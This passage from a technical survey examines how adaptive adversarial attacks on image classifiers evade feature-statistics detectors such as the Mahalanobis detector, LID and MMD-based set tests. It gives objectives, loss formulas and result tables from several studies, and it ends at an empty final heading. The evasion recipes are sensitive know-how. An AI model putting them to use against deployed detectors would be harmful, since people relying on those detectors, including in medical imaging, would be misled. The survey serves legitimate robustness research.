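The attacks on DkNN changed which training examples were nearest to the input. Feature matching is a more general approach in which the attacker alters an image until its features, or some statistic of them, resemble those of clean data. The attacker can match a single clean image, a detector score in the normal range, the typical features of a class or the distribution of a whole set of images.

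### Copying the features of one image

Sabour and colleagues (2016) published the simplest version in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. The attacker chooses a layer $\ell$ and a clean image $g$ from another class, called the guide, then looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|f_\ell(x+\delta) - f_\ell(g)\|_2^2$$

The objective has no term for the classifier's label, but if the match is close enough, the classifier also gives the altered image the guide's label. Papernot and McDaniel used this method in the first layer when they attacked DkNN.

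An attack that matches clean features in one layer may not match them in others. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) measured the distances from each of a set of ship images to many horse images in several layers of a CIFAR-10 network. The distances in layers 2 and 5 had an average rank correlation of 0.77, so a horse image close to a ship image in one of these layers was usually close in the other. The correlation between layers 2 and 14 was only 0.16. A guide image that is easy to copy in an early layer may therefore be hard to copy in a late one.

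### Adding the detector's score to the objective

The attacker can instead lower the detector's score directly. Let $L$ be a classification loss that is low when the network outputs the target label $t$, and let $s$ be the detector's suspicion score. The general form of the attack is

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda\, s(x+\delta) \qquad \text{subject to } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

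where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $\lambda$ sets the importance of evading the detector. With $\lambda = 0$, this is an ordinary detector-unaware attack. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack may lower the score without changing the label, so attackers usually try several values.

Ma and colleagues' attack on LID had this form and failed because the nearest neighbours changed as the input moved. The Mahalanobis score doesn't have that problem. Its means and covariance stay fixed during the attack, and the gradient of the distance to the target class is

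$$\nabla_x d_t(x) = 2\,J(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x) - \mu_t\right)$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the attacker a strong gradient in the very directions to which the detector is most sensitive. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the slope of the squared distance is 1 at the point (2, 0) and 50 at (0, 1). Gradient descent will therefore correct the most conspicuous deviations first.

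### Lee and colleagues' adaptive test

Lee and colleagues tested their detector against one adaptive attack, which had full access to the classifier, the class means and the covariance. They generated what they call garbage images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a target class:

$$\min_{x}\; \left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)$$

One version used only the final features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet, and another used the output of every residual block. The resulting images looked like random noise, yet the classifier assigned them to the target class. In both versions, the Mahalanobis detector separated them from real test images better than LID or two scores based on softmax probabilities did. Lee and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to such attacks, though they show the results only in charts, without exact figures.

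The test's objective has no original photograph and no perturbation budget. It therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can make a small change to a real photograph that alters its label and keeps its Mahalanobis distance low, which is the main question about adversarial examples. A photograph of a cat may be a much better starting point than an image that looks like noise, because its features are already ordinary in every layer and the attacker has to move them from the region of one class to that of another.

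The attack also ignored part of the detector, the small change it makes to each input to bring it closer to a class mean. Lee and colleagues found this step very useful for detecting garbage images. That makes sense because the attack has already minimised the distance to a class mean, so a further step may reduce it very little, whereas the same step can bring a clean image noticeably closer. A stronger attack would include this step and the layer weights in its objective.

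### Pulling features towards a clean class

Simple feature-based detectors had worked extremely well on medical images. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) extended the hierarchical feature constraint, their 2021 attack on such detectors. They first tried to explain why ordinary attacks are so easy to detect.

Take a network with two classes, and let $z_i$ be a feature in its last hidden layer, with weights $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ for the two classes. If the attacker wants class 1, which currently has probability $p_1$, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

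$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

The weights are fixed and $1-p_1$ is always positive, so the gradient for each feature has the same sign at every step. An attack that keeps reducing the loss therefore pushes each feature in the same direction throughout. With more classes, Yao and colleagues prove this only for features whose weight for the target class is at least as large as their weight for every other class.

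The theorem doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that the features become outliers. Training pushes the features of clean target-class images in the same direction as the attack does, so an adversarial example is an outlier only if its features move further than theirs. Iterative attacks such as BIM can easily overshoot, because they use only the sign of the pixel gradient and keep the same step size even when $1-p_1$ is nearly zero.

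#### How the constraint works

The attacker needs the classifier and its training data but doesn't need to know which detector is in use. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. In every layer, fit a Gaussian mixture to the features of training images from the target class. A mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, so it can describe a class whose features form more than one cluster.
2. At each step of the attack, find the Gaussian in each layer under which the altered image's features are most probable.
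3. Add the squared Mahalanobis distances to the means of these Gaussians to the classification loss, and change the image to reduce the total.

The combined loss is

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{class}} + \sum_{\ell} \frac{\lambda_\ell}{2}\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,m}\right)^\top \Sigma_{\ell,m}^{-1}\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the chosen Gaussian in layer $\ell$. Each $\lambda_\ell$ is 1 divided by the number of channels in the layer, which stops wide layers from dominating the sum.

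With a single Gaussian per layer, the penalty is the Mahalanobis distance to the target class, with a separate covariance for each class. Using a mixture instead adds little. On retinal photographs, the average AUROC over six detectors was 55.4% with one Gaussian and 50.4% with 64.

#### Results with changes of one brightness level

Yao and colleagues used three sets of medical images: retinal photographs with or without signs of diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and 3D brain scans with four causes of bleeding. They let the attack change each pixel by at most 1/256, or about one brightness level.

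The table shows results for PGD. Each cell gives the percentage for the ordinary attack, then for the attack with the constraint. Detection rates are at a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Detector | Retinas, AUROC | Retinas, detection rate | Chest X-rays, AUROC | Chest X-rays, detection rate | Brain scans, AUROC | Brain scans, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |
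| LID | 99.6 / 73.2 | 98.6 / 35.5 | 100 / 49.1 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 49.3 | 100 / 23.1 |
| Density | 99.4 / 73.4 | 98.6 / 13.2 | 100 / 82.3 | 100 / 50.5 | 100 / 61.5 | 100 / 23.1 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 61.9 / 35.9 | 9.1 / 0.0 | 49.2 / 26.2 | 22.7 / 0.0 | 100 / 43.7 | 100 / 1.5 |
| Support vector machine on features | 99.8 / 23.1 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 100 / 5.8 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 51.5 |
| Neural network on features | 100 / 58.6 | 100 / 8.2 | 100 / 33.7 | 100 / 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

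The constrained attack still produced the attacker's desired diagnosis for 99.5% of retinal images, 90.9% of chest X-rays and 100% of brain scans. Yao and colleagues also added the constraint to three other attacks, including CW. Across all twelve combinations of attack and image set, the Mahalanobis detection rate was zero and the LID detection rate was at most 35.5%.

An AUROC near zero means that the detector almost always scored adversarial examples as more normal than clean images. The scores still separated the two groups, but in the wrong order. If clean features follow a Gaussian in 512 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 512, with a standard deviation of about 32. A squared distance of 100 would be abnormally small, and a detector could flag it for that reason. Yao and colleagues trained their detectors only on ordinary attacks, so the detectors could not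 have learned to do this. The attacker could probably respond by aiming for a typical distance instead of the smallest possible one.

The test sets were fairly small. The brain scan results come from only about 75 scans, because most of the available scans were used to train the classifier and the detectors.

#### Comparison with other adaptive attacks

Yao and colleagues compared their constraint with two versions of Sabour and colleagues' attack, one with a random guide and one with the guide whose features were closest to the input's. They also tested attacks that add a density or LID penalty to the classification loss. All the attacks used BIM with a budget of 1/256. The table gives AUROCs on retinal photographs and, in the last column, the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label.

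| Attack | Density | Mahalanobis | LID | Support vector machine | Neural network | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guide | 75.1 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 48.2 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| Closest guide | 77.0 | 64.0 | 91.0 | 13.0 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Density penalty | 51.6 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 45.3 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| LID penalty | 87.6 | 85.4 | 93.4 | 61.2 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Hierarchical feature constraint | 74.2 | 6.4 | 78.3 | 28.6 | 60.0 | 99.5 |

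The constraint was by far the best attack on the Mahalanobis detector, and also the best on LID and the neural network. The density penalty was better against the density detector, as expected, since it targets that detector. The LID penalty was the least effective attack even against LID, which fits with the problem of changing neighbours. The comparison omits an obvious attack, a direct penalty on the Mahalanobis score. This would resemble the constraint with one Gaussian per layer, so it might do about as well.

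On chest X-rays, too, the constraint worked best against the Mahalanobis, LID and neural network detectors, and the density penalty against the density detector. The published detector scores for a random guide on chest X-rays are identical to those for the closest guide on retinas, so one set is probably a misprint.

#### Attacks on a copied network and on CIFAR-10

The constraint often helped attacks evade detection when the attacker used a substitute network with the same architecture and training data. With a budget of 4/256, it lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector from 100.0% to 9.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on retinal images, but only from 95.4% to 85.9% for one trained on chest X-rays. The constraint also made the attack fool the classifier less often, lowering its success rate from 83.2% to 68.2% on retinal images and from 85.8% to 76.4% on chest X-rays.

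The attack was much less effective on ordinary photographs. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for BIM without and then with the constraint.

| Largest change per pixel | Density | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/256 | 76.4 / 30.1 | 91.4 / 82.7 | 80.8 / 58.7 |
| 16/256 | 87.5 / 24.0 | 99.0 / 76.4 | 90.3 / 54.1 |

The larger budget made ordinary BIM easier to detect, but it made the constrained attack harder to detect because the attacker had more room to correct the features. The Mahalanobis detector still had an AUROC of 76.4% on natural images, compared with 0% on chest X-rays at one sixteenth of the budget. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to medical networks' features changing more in response to a small perturbation.

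### Matching a whole set of images

A set of adversarial images can be detectable even when each image would pass a detector on its own. For example, if a hundred images all had features exactly at a class mean, each would pass the Mahalanobis detector, but the features of a hundred clean images would vary more. Set-based detectors therefore test whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as clean images. Kaya and colleagues designed the statistical indistinguishability attack to evade these detectors.

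The attack uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of examples differ. For a set $X$ of altered images and a set $G$ of clean guides, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_\ell^2(G, X) = \operatorname{mean}\, k(g, g') + \operatorname{mean}\, k(x, x') - 2\operatorname{mean}\, k(g, x)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are different guides, $x$ and $x'$ are different altered images, and $k$ measures similarity in layer $\ell$:

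$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f_\ell(a)-f_\ell(b)\|_2^2}{2\sigma_\ell^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. If the two sets have the same distribution, an image is on average as similar to images in the other set as to those in its own, so the MMD is close to zero.

The attack changes a batch of images together. With $\delta_j$ as the change to image $x_j$, $t_j$ as its target label and $\Delta$ as all the changes, it minimises

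$$\min_{\Delta}\; \gamma\sum_\ell \mathrm{MMD}_\ell(G, X_0+\Delta) + \sum_j L(x_j+\delta_j,\, t_j)$$

where $X_0$ contains the original images. Kaya and colleagues used batches of 250 and limited the change to 0.03 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. They chose guides whose predicted labels matched the target labels, and averaged the MMD over three guide sets so that the attack wouldn't fit the peculiarities of one.

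#### Why one layer was not enough

Kaya and colleagues first matched the feature statistics of clean data only in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. SAMMD, a set-based detector that uses that layer, had detected every test batch of 30 ordinary PGD examples, but it detected only 1% of batches of 100 examples from the new attack. Similar detectors in layers up to the fourteenth still detected 80 to 100% of these batches.

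Matching an earlier layer had the same problem. When the attack matched layer 5, the detection rate for batches of 100 was 3% in layer 5 but 100% in layer 14. Evidently, a perturbation can remove an anomaly in one layer while leaving or creating one in another.

They then matched every layer at once, giving each layer the same weight. The detection rate for batches of 100 fell to between 0 and 3% in every layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier. The weight $\gamma$ controls the trade-off:

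| $\gamma$ | Images that fool the classifier | Batches of 300 that SAMMD detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

SAMMD needed far more data to detect the attack. With 1,000 adversarial examples for tuning and another 1,000 for testing, it detected the batch in 78% of trials, with a false alarm rate of 4%. The best single-layer detector, also tested on 1,000 examples, detected the batch in only 27% of trials, with a false alarm rate of about 8%. A defender may rarely have so many examples, and set-based detectors assume that the whole batch is either adversarial or clean.

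The attack can also evade a detector that doesn't use MMD. Kaya and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the features of altered images from those of clean ones, using 300 images for training and 300 for testing. The classifier detected the attack in at most 6% of trials.

#### Detectors that score one input at a time

The attack also evaded detectors that examine single images, though Kaya and colleagues hadn't adapted it to any of them. The table gives each detector's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 when it catches 95% of adversarial examples, a setting at which random guessing would also give a rate of 95%.

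| Detector | What it uses | PGD | Statistical indistinguishability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Density in the last hidden layer | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | A Gaussian mixture for each class in the last hidden layer | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | Changes in the logits when noise is added | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | Nearest-neighbour statistics from several layers | 83% | 90% |

Kaya and colleagues say the attack defeated five detectors, these four and SAMMD. LID and the Mahalanobis detector are not among them, but I-Defender is closely related to the Mahalanobis detector, and JTLA resembles the neighbour-based methods. JTLA's result is weak evidence of a successful evasion, because JTLA was already poor at detecting ordinary PGD.

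The attack worked less well when the attacker had only a substitute network. With one ResNet-50 as the substitute and another as the target, 46% of the images fooled the target. The best layer's detector detected 19% of the attack's batches of 50 and 84% of its batches of 100. It detected every batch of PGD examples at both sizes, so matching the substitute's features still made the attack somewhat harder to detect.

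Kaya and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network. With the usual budget, 42% of images fooled it, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased the success rate to 82%, but the detection rate rose only to 46%.

### Making out-of-distribution inputs look familiar

An attacker can also change the features of an out-of-distribution input so that it evades detection. The attacker may not care which label the classifier gives, so the objective can omit the classification loss and only lower the detection score. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tried this on a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the out-of-distribution inputs. He ran 30 steps of FGSM on 128 images and measured the AUROC when the largest change to any pixel was 1/255.

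| Score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Highest softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |

The Mahalanobis detector had been excellent at this difficult task, but a change of one brightness level made it worse than guessing. An attacker could also cause false alarms as well as avoid detection. A tiny change to a photograph of a crab, a class the network knew, raised its score from about 1,000 to about 2,800, which is typical of unfamiliar images.

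The attack's effect depended heavily on image resolution. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, but the network needs 384 by 384, so Fort enlarged them before the attack. This gave the attacker 144 times as many pixels to change. When he attacked the small images and then enlarged them, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 93.11%. The main result therefore overstates the danger for a system that accepts only small images, though it may be more realistic for one that accepts high-resolution photographs.

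Relative Mahalanobis distance was clearly more robust than the ordinary distance at high resolution, but not at low resolution, where its AUROC fell to 90.13%. Its advantage was small with house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary distance fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, and the relative distance from 97.19% to 43.22%.

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. The attack lowered the AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance to 69.82% and 68.53% for the single networks, but only to 78.64% for the pair. Fort lists the pair's loss as 9.05 points, but a drop from its starting AUROC of 97.69% is a loss of 19.05 points.

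### Large changes that keep the label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a preprint from July 2026, reports an even more complete evasion of a Mahalanobis detector, but with a very different kind of input. Unlike in an ordinary adversarial example, the change is large and the classifier keeps the correct label, although a person may no longer recognise anything. The attack solves

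$$\min_{x'}\; L(x', y) + \lambda\, d_{\text{Maha}}(x') \qquad \text{subject to } \|x'-x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the original label. The constraint is a minimum change instead of a maximum. In a small pilot with five people, participants recognised 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 9% of images with an $L_2$ change of 12, even though the classifier still got them all right.

Without the Mahalanobis penalty, the detector flagged every altered image at a false alarm rate of 5%. The next table shows the results as Borji increased the penalty while holding the $L_2$ change at about 12.

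| $\lambda$ | Images that keep their label | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |

A very small penalty was enough to avoid detection without weakening the attack. The result was the same when Borji tested the images on a detector fitted to different data. The attacker could therefore estimate the detector's means and covariance from other data and still evade it, which weakens Lee and colleagues' argument that knowing these values is a strong assumption.

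The drop from 100% to 0% doesn't show that ordinary adversarial examples can evade the detector as easily. This attack can keep the features near the original class and change the pixels as much as necessary, whereas an ordinary attack has to move the features to another class with a small perturbation. Borji's detector flagged 98% of ordinary PGD examples, but those were made without a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance.

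The result is more directly relevant to the garbage images that the Mahalanobis detector caught in 2018, since both kinds of image can look like noise to a person. But Borji's attack started from a real photograph and kept the classifier's loss in the objective, and his detector did not change the input. Any of these differences might explain why his images evaded detection and the earlier ones didn't.

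Borji also reports that an attack on two layers at once evaded all four Gaussian-based detectors tested. Each detector used shared or class-specific covariances in one of the two layers. The original attack also worked on an adversarially trained network. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43 to 50% of the altered images even before the attacker added the penalty.

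## Why are feature statistics easy to imitate?

The attacks that evaded these detectors made an altered image's features look normal for the wrong class. An invented example with two classes shows that an attacker may have to move the features only slightly past the decision boundary to do this.

### An illustration with two classes

Suppose a network has only two final features. Clean inputs have mean (−3, 0) in class A and (3, 0) in class B, and within each class the two features are independent with variance 1. The classifier chooses the class with the nearer mean, so its decision boundary is the line where the first feature is zero. The detector accepts an input if its squared distance to the nearer mean is at most 5.99, a threshold that covers 95% of clean data.

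An attacker starts with a class A input at (−3, 0) and moves its features straight towards class B:

| Distance moved | First feature | Label | Squared distance to nearer mean | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | A | 0 | accepts |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | A | 6.25 | flags |
| 3.01 | 0.01 | B | 8.94 | flags |
| 3.56 | 0.56 | B | 5.95 | accepts |
| 6 | 3 | B | 0 | accepts |
| 8.5 | 5.5 | B | 6.25 | flags |

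The label changes after a move of 3, where the detector still flags the input. After a move of slightly more than 3.55, about 18% further, the detector accepts the input as a member of class B. After a move of 6, the input's features exactly match the class B average.

The same detector can therefore do very well against minimal attacks and fail against high-confidence ones. In this model, class B's logit exceeds class A's by six times the first feature. A CW attack with κ = 0 stops at the boundary, where the detector catches it, but the detector misses an attack with κ = 3.4. With κ = 33, the attack overshoots class B and the detector catches it again.

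Real networks show both outcomes. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary attacks turned the features of medical images into extreme outliers. But in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial MNIST digits formed clusters in the last layer that overlapped the clean clusters with the same predicted label. Their evidence for the overlap includes a two-dimensional picture of one network's features. They suspect that this overlap limits all detectors that rely on distances between features.

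A lower false alarm rate makes the attacker's task easier. At a rate of 1%, the detector in the illustration would accept squared distances up to 9.21. An input exactly on the boundary has a squared distance of 9, so the detector would give no protection along this path. At a rate of 20%, the attacker would have to move about 4.21, and at 50%, about 4.82.

Using only two features also makes the detector look more effective than it would be with many, because ordinary variation in many other directions can hide a large deviation in one, as it did in Ren and colleagues' simulation. With 512 features, and the classes still six standard deviations apart in just one of them, the detector would accept squared distances up to about 566. An average clean input moved to the boundary would reach only about 520, so the detector could catch the attack only through its side effects in the other directions.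 An attacker who knows this can try to remove those side effects.

### Thousands of pixel values, a handful of scores

The illustration lets the attacker move the features directly, but a real attacker can only change the image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, whereas a detector may check only five layer scores. If $s(x)$ contains the five scores and they vary smoothly, a very small change $\delta$ to the image has the effect

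$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + G\,\delta$$

where $G$ is a matrix with five rows and 3,072 columns. Keeping all five scores the same means solving $G\,\delta = 0$, which is five equations in 3,072 unknowns. At least 3,067 independent directions remain in which the attacker can change the image without changing the scores, to a first approximation.

The attacker also needs one of those directions to make the wrong label more likely. Let $g$ be the gradient of the wrong class's lead over the correct class. A suitable direction exists unless $g$ is an exact linear combination of the five score gradients. In practice the attacker's task is easier, because the scores only have to stay within a normal range.

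The argument so far is linear algebra, but it applies only to small steps and smooth scores. LID and the neighbour vote fail the smoothness condition whenever the list of neighbours changes. The count supports the conjecture that an attacker can usually combine enough small steps to cross the boundary, but does not prove it.

Having thousands of free directions also doesn't limit the size of the change needed, because all of them may barely affect the label. To keep the scores fixed, the attacker can use only the part of $g$ perpendicular to all the score gradients. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $g$ and the space spanned by those gradients. In the linear approximation, the attacker needs an $L_2$ change $1/\sin\varphi$ times as large as without the detector. For an angle of 30°, the change doubles. For 5°, it is about 11 times as large, and people might well notice it.

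An attacker who matches all 512 final features of a clean image still has at least 2,560 free directions in which to change the input. But an early layer may have tens of thousands of activations, so matching all of them gives more equations than unknowns, and usually only the clean image itself will satisfy them. Detectors don't require such an exact match. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, averages each channel over the image and then reduces the layer to a single distance, so many different feature vectors get the same score.

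### Very different images can have the same features

Networks also discard information between input and output. A classifier has to discard some, since it should give the same label to a dog photographed from the left and from the right. But it may also discard information that a person would not ignore.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with "model metamers", inputs that differ physically but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. They repeatedly adjusted random noise until its activations matched those of a natural image or sound. They kept a metamer only if its activations were far closer to the original's than those of random pairs of training examples are to each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original.

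People then sorted the images from ten networks into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early stages but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images. In a similar speech test, people had to identify a word from 793 possibilities, and their accuracy also fell sharply for metamers from late stages. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

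A detector that uses only the matched layer cannot distinguish such noise from the natural image, however it computes its score, because the features are practically identical. This experimental result about the information missing from features goes beyond the counting argument because it involves whole feature vectors.

Feather and colleagues started from noise and put no limit on the distance from any photograph, whereas an adversarial example has to stay close to its original. Their result therefore doesn't show that *small* changes are enough. They also point out that metamers and susceptibility to attack are only loosely related. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the network resisted attacks.

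The metamers were often specific to one network. Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. An attacker may therefore be able to match one network's features by exploiting peculiarities that another network does not share.

### Small changes can carry real evidence for the wrong class

A small change to an image can move its features all the way to another class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this is possible because classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can alter with changes too small for people to see.

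In their definition, a pattern is a function $h$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a pattern is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,h(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,h(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps predict an image's label but stops doing so when an adversary makes small changes to the image. By "feature" they mean any function of the image, rather than an activation in a hidden layer. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not it is robust.

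#### Training on images that look mislabelled

To show that these patterns are not specific to one network, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network gave it a different label $t$, then relabelled the image as $t$. To a person, the new training set looked full of mistakes, such as cats labelled as trucks. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images.

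The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have learned almost nothing useful. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a harder version, where every class received a fixed wrong label, so that anything a person could see in the training images suggested the wrong answer on the test set.

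In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered an image until its features in the last hidden layer resembled those of an unrelated target image. With a standard network, the result still looked more like the starting image. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. A network trained on such images, labelled with the classes of their targets, classified 81.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The matched features evidently carried much of the information that identifies a class.

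If this is right, an adversarial example contains some of the same evidence for the wrong class that the network uses in clean images of that class. The network would respond to this evidence as it normally does, so a detector that uses the network's features would measure normal values. The conclusion about detectors is an inference, since neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Crawford and colleagues tested one.

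#### A short move in pixels, a long one in Mahalanobis distance

Ilyas and colleagues also proved a result for two Gaussian classes that links these patterns to the Mahalanobis distance. The two-class illustration shows the idea. Suppose its two coordinates now describe the image itself, and we shrink the first one tenfold, so that the means are at −0.3 and 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. All Mahalanobis distances stay the same, so the classifier and the detector behave as before. But the attacker has to move the image only slightly more than 0.355, instead of 3.55, to get past both.

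Their theorem measures how much an attack can increase the loss of the fitted Gaussian model. If clean data have variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their principal directions and $C$ is the strength of a penalty on large changes, the increase is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\lambda_i}{C\lambda_i-1}\right)^2 - d$$

provided that $C$ is large enough to keep every denominator positive. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With $C = 2$ and two variances of 2, it is about 1.6. With variances of 3.4 and 0.6, it is about 35. Directions in which clean data vary little thus give the attacker the most leverage.

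The theorem concerns a model of the input, not the hidden layers of a deep network, and it doesn't show that an attack will evade a detector. The Mahalanobis detector is also most sensitive to changes in low-variance directions, so moving features along those directions helps an attacker evade it only if the features end up near another class rather than in the empty space between classes.

#### Attacks that use other weaknesses

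Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns, citing ones that Nakkiran constructed. Crawford and colleagues measured how common such cases are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. They checked how much an adversarial image changed the four networks' average output. A large change suggests that the attack altered a pattern all the networks rely on, while a very small one suggests a weakness specific to the attacked network.

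The table shows their results for PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. In the last column, "barely changed" means changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images with the original label and clean images with the target label.

| Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Attacked network's accuracy | Successful attacks that barely changed the other networks' output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
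| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Small attacks often exploited weaknesses specific to one network, while larger ones nearly always altered patterns that the other networks used too. This resembles the two-class illustration, in which a minimal attack ends in the empty region between the classes and a stronger one ends among the clean examples of the wrong class. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Crawford and colleagues measured the outputs of other networks, not the distances that detectors use.

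They also made adversarial examples that fooled one network but left the others' outputs unchanged. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training, 85.7% of these images returned to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. The ordinary examples are more stable, as one would expect if they contain patterns that the network learned to recognise under such changes.

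Researchers still disagree about whether the patterns are useful in the same sense as natural ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions this, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

### What would a robust detector imply?

None of these arguments proves that a detector must fail. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ could build a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

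A detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for a clean input $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and, for every other input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. The new classifier never rejects anything. Given an input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, output the label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and output that input's label.
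3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose that an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat{x}$, a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

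$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust within this distance and accepts $x'$, so the label of $x'$ must be correct too. The new classifier is right on every image for which the detector is robust. If a detector is robust for 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the classifier gets at least 90% right under any attack of up to 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of got about 79% right.

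The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a detector that rejects every input with a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$. An attacker who moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot get a wrong label accepted, because the point halfway between $x$ and the altered input is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both and would have to have two different labels. With unlimited computing time, detection is therefore easier than classification by only a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

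#### Checking published claims

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For each, he subtracted the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This gives a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the detector would be robust if its reported rates held for every attack within the budget. The table shows the three detectors most relevant here.

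| Detector | Image set and budget | Implied robust share | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $L_2$ norm of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ norm of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any then known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks, so their detection rates probably do not hold for the worst attack. Some results from adaptive tests were also implausible. Raghuram and colleagues reported that their MNIST detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ norm of up to 8.9, at a false alarm rate of at most 20%. That limit is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another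 class, so an attacker could replace the digit with a genuine image of a different one.

#### How much the theorem settles

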